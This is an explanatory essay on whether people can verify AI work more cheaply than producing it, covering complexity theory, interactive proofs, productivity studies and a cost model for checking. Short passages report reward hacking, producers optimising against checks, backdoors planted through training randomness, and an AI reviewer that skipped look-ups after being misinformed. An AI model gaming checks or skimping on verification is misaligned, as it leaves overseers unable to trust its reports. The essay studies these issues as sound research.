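# Will people still be paid to check work when AI produces more of it, and better, than they can?

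## Is checking easier than producing in principle?

AI now produces text, code, proofs and analysis faster than people can, and often better. A common answer to what people will still do is that they will check its work. The hope that they can check what they could not have produced usually rests on an idea from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by how fast the effort of solving them grows with their size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the input, such as n² or n³ but not 2ⁿ. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not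 in P, so that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved this.

### What P and NP show

The Hamiltonian cycle problem is to decide whether, given some cities and the direct roads between them, a round trip can visit every city exactly once. If someone proposes a trip through twenty cities, checking it means looking up twenty roads on the map and making sure that no city repeats. Finding one by trying every order means going through up to 19!/2 of them, about 6 × 10¹⁶. Cleverer methods exist, but no known method runs in polynomial time, and a fast method for this problem would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Factoring is also easier to check than to do. Splitting 8,051 by trial division means trying the primes in turn up to the twenty-third, 83, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

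The theory supports a narrower claim than the slogan that verification (checking a piece of work) is easier than generation (producing it). A correct "yes" answer to an NP problem is quick to check if it comes with its certificate, and if P ≠ NP, then for some of these problems no program finds the answers quickly on every input. The claim doesn't cover "no" answers. If the twenty cities allow no such round trip, nobody knows of a short certificate that would prove it in every case. The claim also doesn't cover tasks without an exact criterion of success, and "quick" refers to the number of steps a program takes, not the time a person spends checking.

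### The halting objection

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), attacks the slogan in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. The argument is short enough to set out in full:

1. The intuition that verification is easier than generation comes from thinking about problems in NP.
2. A problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to verify.
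3. So P ≠ NP supports only this: among problems whose solutions are easy to verify, verifying is easier than generating.
4. Outside that class the order can reverse. Writing a program that halts is trivial, while no method can tell, for an arbitrary program, whether it halts.
5. Therefore verification is not easier than generation in general.

The claim about arbitrary programs is Alan Turing's theorem. Suppose a program H could determine whether any given program halts. Then one could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". Whatever H outputs about D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

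The argument refutes the slogan, but it may not compare the right things. One reply to Wentworth points out that generating means finding a solution to a given problem in the NP cases, but finding a problem that has a given solution in the halting case. The producer chooses which halting program to write, while the verifier must handle any program. Factoring can be reversed in the same way. Anyone can produce a semiprime by multiplying two primes, but verifying that a number is a semiprime, given only the number, requires factoring it, as far as anyone knows. This difficulty disappears if the producer also supplies the two primes.

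Checking can never be harder than solving when the producer and checker face the same instance of a fixed problem and the checker chooses what counts as evidence. A checker who knows the solving method can ignore the evidence, run the method and look at the result. So checking is harder only when the producer knows something about the work that the checker has not received.

That suggests the practical answer several replies give, which is that a buyer can reject work that is too hard to check. Suppose a buyer orders a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic and stops if it finds one. The buyer can send it back and ask for another. More generally, the buyer can require a proof that the program halts and reject any program whose proof is too hard to follow. Websites do something similar. Harmless HTML is easy to write but hard to verify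 as harmless, so many sites accept only a simpler format in which users cannot express the harmful things.

Refusing work that isn't in checkable form also loses the good work that nobody could put in that form. If the work is programs that must halt, the loss is almost nothing, because a program without loops or recursive calls always halts and a great many programs can be written that way. The loss may be large for work whose value lies in being new and strange, and complexity classes don't help estimate it.

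### "Easier than producing" and "easy"

People in this dispute often confuse the claim that checking work is easy with the weaker claim that checking is easier than producing. If a job takes a thousand hours and a sound check of it takes five hundred, only the weaker claim is true. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess is that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks verifying solutions is generally "easy" in some sense. Wentworth reports that Christiano's own summary is the weaker "verification is easier than generation". Wentworth argues that if the stronger claim is true, delegation is viable in some deep and general way. The weaker claim implies only that checking takes less work than redoing the job, which could still be a lot of work.

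Jan Leike, then working on alignment at the AI developer OpenAI, defends the weaker claim in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022). He calls it "a very general property that holds across many domains". For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play, and buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. He also gives figures for peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about twelve to review, yet separate committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time, and reviewers can agree and still be wrong.

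Leike adds an argument about alignment research. If a good idea in the field were no easier to evaluate than to think up, a person who found one could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to find it independently. That would be odd, though perhaps not impossible, since people also adopt ideas because they trust the person who had them. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that runs a podcast, Leike claims only that evaluation is easier for "a lot of tasks that we care about".

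How much the everyday cases prove depends on the standard the checker has to meet. Wentworth argues that reviewers find peer review easy because nobody requires them to catch every problem, and that if missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Someone replied in the same thread that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either, and that a meaningful probability of catching a fault is enough for delegating work. Both points seem right, but Wentworth's is about certifying that no faults remain, while the reply is about finding faults, which is a different job.

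### One flaw and no flaws

One input on which a program misbehaves is enough to show that it has a bug. Showing by testing that it has no bugs requires trying every possible input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, which would take about 10²² years to try at a billion tests a second. *The verification asymmetry* (Saghir, 2026) uses this difference to explain where AI agents do well in computer security, since an attacker needs only one bug while a defender needs to know that there are none.

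Writers on security have concluded from the asymmetry that no amount of favourable evidence can confirm a system as secure. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, holds this view, and Schneier, in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, quotes a paper by Cormac Herley saying that observation can show a system to be insecure but never secure. Taken by itself, this conclusion goes too far, because mathematicians establish universal claims all the time, and a proof about a program covers all its inputs at once. But a proof covers only what its statement mentions. UW PLSE's *When is a Verified Program Secure?* (2026) gives the example of speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it is clear whether they are needed and can leak secrets in doing so. This is hardware behaviour, so a proof that a program meets its specification (the exact statement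 of what it should do) may not cover it.

An assistant that points out flaws changes the checker's job from finding them to confirming them. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on using AI to help people evaluate AI, Leike describes a code base too large for a person to review reliably. If a second model identifies an input and the line where the code goes wrong, the person can confirm the bug much more easily than they could have found it. The commenter quoted above on death sentences makes the same point in reply to Wentworth, and asks for a counterexample in which a vulnerability's existence remains hard to verify after someone has pointed it out. The best place to look might be contests for writing C programs that look innocent but aren't, though the commenter found that laypeople could recognise the trick in these programs fairly quickly once shown it.

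Wentworth answers that people would mostly fail to notice such counterexamples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence. This is a fair point, but the question can be tested. Researchers can look for flaws that take an expert one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and in software they can settle a dispute over a vulnerability by carrying out the attack.

Another commenter raises what looks like the more serious difficulty. Suppose the assistant points out a flaw, the programmer fixes it, and they repeat this until the assistant finds nothing more to report. This is evidence that the code is sound only to the extent that the assistant would have reported any remaining flaw, and the checker doesn't know how likely that is.

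### Producers who aim at the check

A check that catches most honest mistakes can be nearly worthless when the producer optimises against it. Suppose a check passes each wrong answer with a probability of 1 percent, independently of the others. A producer who tries 300 wrong answers on a copy of the check has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that passes, and can then submit that one.

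This requires no malice, only a training process that rewards passing. Beren (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design*, reports that reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting the check instead of doing the task, has grown worse and more sophisticated as developers scale up training on automatically checked tasks. Leike concedes that, in principle, adversarial work may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training a model can plant a backdoor in it, and an evaluator who does not know this will see nothing wrong in the training code. Leike also wonders whether evaluating code is still easier than writing it if the evaluator dare not run it, and allows that rewriting the code from scratch could then be less work. Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result, shows that no general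 method decides any non-trivial property of what programs compute.

### What random questions add

One remedy is a check that the producer cannot predict. If someone claims that a table of numbers C is the product of two other tables, A and B, the checker can test the claim without redoing the multiplication. After receiving C, the checker draws a random string t of zeros and ones, computes Bt and then A(Bt), and compares the result with Ct. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ with probability at least one half. (If an entry in column k is wrong, flipping only the k-th digit of t changes the difference between the results in that entry's row, so at most one of the digit's two values can make the difference zero.) After ten independent draws, a wrong table has less than one chance in a thousand of passing. These odds hold however clever the producer is, because the randomness comes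 from the checker's draws.

Interactive proofs let the checker ask follow-up questions. A powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier, who chooses questions at random. An honest prover must be able to get a true claim accepted, and no prover may have more than a small probability of getting a false claim accepted. An audience member at Leike's talk described a surprising 1990 result that such conversations suffice for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than NP. It includes the problem of whether one side can force a win in a board game. A claim that one side can do so has to cover every reply the opponent might make, so it has no obvious short certificate.

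The method turns the claim into a statement about polynomials over a finite set of numbers. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than ten points, so if the verifier picks a point at random from a billion, it will miss a false polynomial at most once in a hundred million times. A prover who has given a false polynomial will therefore almost always have to defend a false value at the chosen point, which takes another false polynomial. This continues until the verifier reaches a value it can compute itself. The audience member compared this to Pinocchio, and had tried without success to find a useful counterpart for claims in ordinary language. Proposals to have two AI systems debate before a human judge use the general idea, but the theorem depends on exact claims and a verifier that makes no mistakes.

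### A verifier who makes mistakes

People do make slips. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what the theory needs when the verifier is a person with limited time and the prover is a language model. Three numbers have to be known in advance for each round: q, the most often that a correctly performed check would pass a false claim; c, the least often that the person performs the check correctly; and a, the least often that an honest model gives an adequate answer. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most

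q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person starts with an evidence value of 1, divides it by q̄ after each passed check, rejects the claim at the first failure, and accepts it when the value reaches 1/δ. The chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, whatever strategy the model follows. A true claim passes n rounds with probability at least (ac)ⁿ if a and c stay constant. Longer reviews therefore accept fewer false claims but reject more true ones, and for some tasks no length keeps both errors acceptably low.

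Their main example is a conference schedule of ten sessions that a model claims has no conflicts. The claim breaks into 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random in each round. A schedule with a single conflict passes each check 99 times in 100. The resulting bounds for δ = 5 percent are shown below, next to those for the product of two 20 × 20 tables. The first figure for a true schedule follows from their formula with a = 1.

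| Review | Person performs a check correctly (assumed) | Checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule, random requirements | 90% | 332 | 5.0% | practically 0% |
| Table product, random strings | about 99% | 5 | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| Table product, full recomputation | 93.8% | 1 | 6.2% | 93.8% |

Random sampling is a poor way to check the schedule, because it takes 332 passed checks to do what a careful organiser could do by going through all 100 requirements once. It works better for the table product because an error in one cell affects half of all random probes, whereas a conflict between two sessions breaks only one of the 100 requirements. Five small checks of the product meet the target and a full recomputation just misses it, but this result depends on an assumed figure for how taxing the full recomputation is. If that figure is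 halved, the full recomputation meets the target too.

The inputs must meet strict conditions. The claim must be definitely true or false and stay fixed during the review, and the organiser must write the list of requirements before the conversation starts. The model's explanations may guide the questions but do not count as evidence. The figure for human reliability must hold after every possible conversation, even one in which the model arranges accurate answers to make the comparison difficult, so an average success rate over many reviewers is not enough to establish it. Zhang and colleagues exclude creative work, contested judgments and claims about how a program behaves on every input. They ran no human participants, so nobody has yet measured these figures for people.

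They ran simulations in which a second model acted as the verifier and could question freely, with no prescribed checks. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Haiku 4.5, a small model from the AI developer Anthropic, accepted 67 percent of a stronger model's correct initial answers unchanged, and 15 percent of the wrong ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25 percent of the correct answers and 32 percent of the wrong ones, so questioning without a known chance of exposing an error no longer favoured correct answers.

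### Which tasks are easy to check

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the verdict tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked instead of merely passed or failed. Wei wrote the list with AI training in mind, where the check runs an enormous number of times. More is needed when the producer is intent on passing the check. The answer should come with evidence short enough to follow. The claim should either be that something exists, which an example can prove, or break into a complete list that someone can get through. If the list is too long for that, an error has to be likely to show wherever the checker looks, and the producer must not know where that will be.

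A round trip through twenty cities is clearly easier to check than to plan, since checking it takes only twenty look-ups on a map. A nutritional supplement is easier to check than to produce for a buyer with a laboratory, but for hardly anyone else, and Leike says this is why that market fills up with poor products. Leike doubts that anyone has a good way of telling which economic policies are good. A short program can do the twenty look-ups, as it can most checks that are easy in this sense, which is awkward for people who hope to be paid for checking.

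## For which tasks has checking been measured as cheaper than doing?

To find out whether people can check work faster than they can do it, researchers have to time both on the same task, and few have. Most studies time a whole job with and without AI. This can show that AI saved time, but not how long checking took, because the totals also include writing instructions, waiting and fixing the output. The main exception covers office work, where checking took about a quarter as long as doing.

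### Office work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) presents a test of AI models made up of 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's product with the professional's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, won or tied 47.6 percent of the comparisons, and GPT-5 won 39 percent outright.

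The professionals reported taking 404 minutes on average to do a task, and other experts reviewed those reports. Grading took 109 minutes, as tracked by software, or 27 percent as long. Grading time is only a proxy for the time a professional would need to review an AI draft. It could be too high, because a grader had to rank at least two products, which should take longer than approving one. It could also be too low, because two graders agreed only 71 percent of the time, and a more dependable verdict would probably take longer.

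OpenAI announced that models could do these tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts. As Lijo points out in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), that figure counts only the model's time. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, which is 90 times faster than 404 minutes, but somebody then has to read the draft. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what happens if an expert reviews it and redoes the task from scratch when the draft loses. Let M be the model's time, R the review time, H the unaided time and w the model's win rate. The expected time is

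M + R + (1 − w)H = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. An expert who keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough needs 1/w attempts on average. That takes (M + R)/w ≈ 291 minutes, or 1.39 times as fast.

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, model's time only | One draft, then redo | Repeated drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
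| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

Checking a draft takes only about a quarter as long as doing the task, but under these assumptions drafts save time only if w, the share that are good enough, exceeds (M + R)/H, which is about 28 percent. Too few of GPT-4o's drafts were good enough, and an expert who kept asking it for new ones would have taken more than twice as long as one who worked without it.

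The assumption that every losing draft needs a full redo is pessimistic. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29 percent bad or catastrophic, and preferred the AI's version in 23 percent. If only the bad and catastrophic drafts needed redoing, the speed-up would be about 2.2 times. The calculation also understates the benefit of using AI by leaving out the time normally spent reviewing the professional's own work, and overstates it by leaving out the harm from serious mistakes that reviewers miss.

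A more recent study, *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), timed experts who actually worked with AI. It used the same 220 tasks and compared these experts with others working alone. The AI users' recorded times include setting up, prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. They spent about 23 percent less time, weighted by the economic size of their occupations. That makes them about 1.3 times as fast, which is within the range calculated for GPT-5. Their products also seem to have been better. Products from GLM 5.2, a model the researchers ran on their own hardware, matched or beat the AI users' products about half as often as they matched or beat those of experts working alone. However, an AI judge made these comparisons, and it agreed with human experts on only 23 of the 32 that they also judged.

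When GLM 5.2 working alone matched an AI-assisted expert, it finished in about 84 percent less time, but the records don't show how much of the expert's time went on checking.

### The ceiling on the speed-up

If someone reviews every output, the review time limits how much faster the whole job can get. Lijo states the limit in general form. Suppose a task takes H minutes unaided, and that with AI the worker spends P minutes specifying it, L minutes waiting and V minutes reviewing. Any repairs come on top, so the assisted job takes at least P + L + V minutes, and therefore

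speed-up ≤ H / (P + L + V).

This is a version of Amdahl's law from computing, that the part of a job a tool can't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. Even if GPT-5 produced its drafts instantly and never made a mistake, reviewing all of them would limit the speed-up on GDPval to 404/109, or about 3.7. Including the 4.5 minutes GPT-5 takes to generate a draft lowers that limit to 3.56.

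By the same formula, the speed-up would be about 1.5 if experts accepted 60 percent of drafts and redid the rest, 2.1 if they accepted 80 percent, and 2.6 if they accepted 90 percent. Faster checking matters more as the drafts improve. Halving the review time would raise the speed-up only from 1.12 to 1.32 at GPT-5's win rate, but from 3.56 to 6.8 for a perfect model.

These figures set P to zero because the professionals had already written out the requests in full. In ordinary work someone has to write them, and when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 percent of their length, GPT-5 did worse. An hour spent specifying the task would lower the ceiling from 3.56 to 2.3. Automatic tests wouldn't remove this work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models how human effort grows with the size of a task, points out that knowing whether an output is correct isn't enough to work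 out what the correct output is.

A worker can get past the ceiling by leaving some outputs unchecked, which is sensible when errors are rare or do little enough harm, but can also just make the worker look fast. Lijo collects several trials that timed whole jobs. With AI, people doing writing tasks finished in 40 percent less time and got higher grades, while physicians took 119 seconds longer per case and reasoned better. Consultants with AI and some training in prompting took 26 minutes instead of 38 on a business problem that researchers had chosen because the AI handled it badly, and they were wrong more often. None of these results shows how much of the time went to checking, and the consultants may have been quick partly because they did little of it.

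### Software

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has run two trials of how AI affects the speed of experienced open-source developers (METR, 2026). In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), although the developers believed it had made them faster.

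Lijo reanalysed the data and found that AI added 19 percent to the time for a typical task and 24 percent to the total hours. The data are also compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of the tasks. After a reviewer had looked at the code, developers spent 14.9 minutes on further fixes when AI was allowed and 9.7 when it wasn't. This may hint at lower quality with AI, but the difference could be due to chance.

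The tools have changed a lot since then, and METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, suggests that AI now saves developers time. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4 percent less, though both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9 percent. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the developers and tasks with most to gain from AI were dropping out. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers, and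 estimated a 20 percent speed-up using assumptions that deliberately favoured a large effect.

People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in spring 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much. These answers are weak evidence of the size of the gains, because developers in the first trial misjudged their own speed-up by about 40 percentage points. The distinction between speed and value is still useful, because someone who produces three times as much code may also give reviewers three times as much to read.

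Some evidence suggests that reviewers' load has grown. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, says engineers at Anthropic reported 67 percent more pull requests per person per day as their use of AI grew. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which someone usually reviews before it goes in. The figure doesn't measure how long the changes wait for review or how carefully anyone reads them.

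Automatic tests can't replace reviewers when code that passes them still isn't good enough to accept, which is often the case. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. That estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, as they accepted only 68 percent of a set of human-written changes that the projects had adopted.

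Maintainers rejected some changes over style or the project's standards, and others because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, could complete tasks of about 50 minutes half the time if passing the tests counted as success, but only tasks of about 8 minutes if a maintainer had to accept the result. The agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would, and newer models may do better. Tests can also fail good work. OpenAI notes that the tests attached to a change are sometimes too strict, because their writers meant them to confirm one particular solution.

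So in software a person still has something to check after the tests have passed, at least by the standards of these maintainers. It is unclear how long this checking takes compared with writing the code. METR asked the maintainers how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write a proper change themselves, but its write-up gives no figures for either.

### Checking what an agent did

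An AI agent that browses the web or uses other programs leaves a trace, a record of its steps and reasons that the user can inspect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people checking such traces, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and shows its steps alongside screenshots.

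In the first study, participants worked with the agent on everyday errands. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find one, and only three of those six participants noticed. The traces were long and repetitive, and several people who doubted the agent's steps chose not to investigate.

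The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished trace. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the specification. Checking took longest with the specification, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. These times include thinking aloud and writing down reasons, and each format had its own tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. That may be why the flowchart did worst, since it showed a plausible plan but hid the agent's mistakes in carrying it out.

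For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with links into the full trace in a new display and compared it with the original. Each participant judged four answers with each display, two of which were wrong.

| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Time when the participant caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
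| Confidence when the participant missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy was two more correct verdicts out of 48. A calculation from the published averages shows that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new one. They caught errors about 15 percent faster with the new display, though with so few people this could be chance. They were also more confident about the errors they missed when using it.

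This is also a problem for the GDPval calculation, which assumes that review catches every bad draft. If about four minutes of checking catches only half of the errors, then four minutes isn't enough for a sound check, and this study doesn't show how long one would take. Many participants in the third study did the task themselves to see whether the agent was right, so checking took them about as much work as doing the task, plus the time spent reading the agent's answer.

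### Why checking has no obvious end

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, calls the time and mental effort of deciding whether AI output is good enough the "verification burden". Feigh's article, which the Kansas Press Association republished as *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, took it to explain why AI is "much more trouble than it's worth", which is a stronger claim than Feigh makes. Feigh says the studies establish only that the speed of generating output is an incomplete measure of productivity, not that there is a universal verification "tax".

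Even Feigh's more careful account relies too heavily on METR's first trial. Feigh says that the developers took longer when the work included a verification step, but METR randomised whether they could use AI, not whether they checked its output. The trial therefore can't show how much of the slowdown came from checking.

Feigh's explanation of why checking is hard is more convincing. People writing a report usually know when it is finished, or good enough. Someone checking it doesn't know where an error would be or what it would look like, so if they find nothing, they can't tell whether the report is sound or they looked in the wrong places. If they do find an error, they have to correct it and then check the correction. Finding nothing also leaves them with no visible progress, which makes it tempting to look less carefully the next time. Airport baggage screeners, for instance, miss rare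 threats more often than common ones.

People who are accountable for the result have another reason to keep checking. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), an interview study of software workers, one participant described reading AI output line by line because "I'm accountable for it", and said that AI had made the work harder. Such interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a rule for when to stop checking would help more than a faster way to read.

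*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) distinguishes this burden, the labour that checking adds, from a verification bottleneck, where the capacity to check limits how much a whole organisation can produce. It treats healthcare as an especially acute case and expects the load to be lighter in software, where automatic tests verify the work. METR's maintainers give some reason to doubt that the load is lighter in software.

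The person who saves time by using AI may not be the one who checks its work. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that when people pass on AI work they have barely checked, the burden moves to colleagues, clients, teachers and judges. The total time spent can also increase. If a writer skips a two-hour check and ten readers then spend twenty minutes each checking the same figures, the readers lose 200 minutes to save the writer 120. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) describes the same effect in research papers, where the author structures an argument once but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. The measured ratios all concern a single checker, so they understate the effort of checking work that many people have to verify separately, and the benefit of making that work easier to verify.

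### Measured and unmeasured tasks

The table below sorts tasks by feedback latency, the time until it becomes clear whether the work was right. The latencies are rough judgements. Only the ratio for office work is based on recorded checking times. The figure for research papers comes from Leike's estimate for peer review, which is a less strict check than certifying that a paper has no faults.

| Task | Feedback latency | Automatic tests | Checking time ÷ doing time |
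|---|---|---|---|
| Small code change | Minutes for the tests, months for how well the code holds up | Yes, but maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that pass | No published figure |
| Errand or look-up by a web agent | Minutes to days | Rarely | No measurement; about 4 minutes per check, which caught about half of the wrong answers |
| Office product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck | Days to months | For parts, such as the arithmetic | 0.27 (109 minutes against 404) |
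| Medical diagnosis | Days to years | For some conditions | No measurement; whole cases took 119 seconds longer with AI |
| Business analysis and advice | Months to years, sometimes never | No | No measurement; whole job up to 30% shorter with AI, with more wrong answers on a task that suited it badly |
| Research paper | Years | Only for parts, such as code or formal proofs | About 0.01, an estimate that nobody timed |

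## How much checking is worth paying for as AI makes fewer errors?

Grading a piece of office work took about a quarter as long as producing it, but that ratio doesn't show whether this is the right amount of checking. The right amount depends on how often the AI makes mistakes, how quickly a checker finds them and how much a missed one costs. Lijo combines these three factors in a small model, using ideas from search theory, which US Navy analysts developed in the 1940s.

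### When to stop looking

Suppose that a share q of the AI's drafts contain one defect that matters, and that a worker checks each draft for V minutes. If there is a defect, the chance of finding it in that time is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/k),

where k is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. With k = 5, five minutes of checking find 63 percent of defects, ten minutes find 86 percent and fifteen find 95 percent. A defect that the worker finds takes R minutes to repair. An escaped defect costs someone c minutes later on.

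Another minute of checking pays only if it saves more than a minute on average. After V minutes, the chance that the draft has a defect the worker hasn't found is q·e^(−V/k). The next minute turns up about 1/k of these defects, and each one found saves c − R minutes. The worker should therefore stop when

q·e^(−V/k) × (c − R)/k = 1.

If the error rate q is below the threshold q* = k/(c − R), even the first minute of checking isn't worth it. Above the threshold, the best checking time is V = k ln(q/q*), which grows with the logarithm of q.

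In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped defect causes a loss of 600 minutes, or ten hours. The threshold is 5/590, about 0.85 percent. The totals below follow from the formulas and include checking, repairs and the damage from escaped defects.

| Drafts with a defect | Best checking time | Drafts that go out with a defect | Cost per draft with the best check | Cost per draft with no check |
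|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 18.3 min | 60 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 5.9 min | 6 min |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 3 min | 3 min |

When an AI errs in 1 percent of drafts instead of 10 percent, the worker spends 11.5 fewer minutes checking each draft, but just as many defects get through. The worker always stops checking when the chance of a remaining defect falls to 0.85 percent, and reaches that point sooner with a better AI. Defects become rarer only if the AI errs in fewer than 0.85 percent of drafts, at which point checking is no longer worthwhile.

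Above the threshold, making the work easier to check reduces escaped defects, and cutting k from 5 minutes to 2.5 halves them. The same change lowers the best checking time from 12.3 minutes to 7.9 when the error rate is 10 percent, but raises it from 50 seconds to just over two minutes when the rate is 1 percent. Better checking tools could therefore create some work for checkers where AI is already fairly reliable.

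The value of checking falls much faster than the error rate. A good check saves almost 42 minutes per draft when the AI's error rate is 10 percent, but only about four seconds when it is 1 percent. If a missed error wasted a thousand hours instead of ten, checking would remain worthwhile until the error rate fell to about 1 in 12,000, and an error rate of 0.5 percent would still justify 20 minutes of checking per draft. Paid checking should therefore disappear first where mistakes do the least harm.

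### Trusting the AI too much

All this assumes that the worker knows the error rate. A worker who believes that the AI errs m times less often than it does will check too little. As long as the worker still checks something, the loss per draft is

k(m − 1 − ln m).

Suppose the AI makes errors in 10 percent of drafts, but the worker believes it's 1 percent. The worker then checks each draft for 50 seconds instead of 12.3 minutes, and 8.5 percent of drafts go out with a defect instead of 0.85 percent. This saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the extra defects lose almost 46 minutes, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only 7 minutes. Once the true error rate is near the threshold, trusting the AI too much hardly matters, because checking is worth so little.

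Lijo tested the prediction on AI reviewers, not on people. The reviewer, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, received briefs with nine figures from companies' quarterly filings, and some briefs had one wrong figure planted in them. It could look up any figure. Under its instructions, each look-up took 3 minutes and each missed error lost ten hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5 percent of briefs had an error.

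When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96 percent of reviews it checked either everything or nothing. When Lijo told it that 3 percent of briefs had an error and the true rate was 30 percent, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. At the stated costs, it saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 to missed errors. Telling it to treat the stated record as unverified didn't help, because in 26 of 40 reviews it called the record unverified and then checked nothing. The reviewer was told its costs, which human workers rarely are, so the test shows little about how people would behave.

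It does show that the result about escaped defects holds only if checking is never complete. Here, a full check of nine look-ups caught every planted error. On such a task, when the AI's error rate falls from 5 percent to 4 percent, checking is no longer worthwhile, and escaped defects rise from zero to 4 percent. Skipping the check still takes less time, at 24 minutes per brief instead of 27, but whoever receives the work gets more errors from the better AI.

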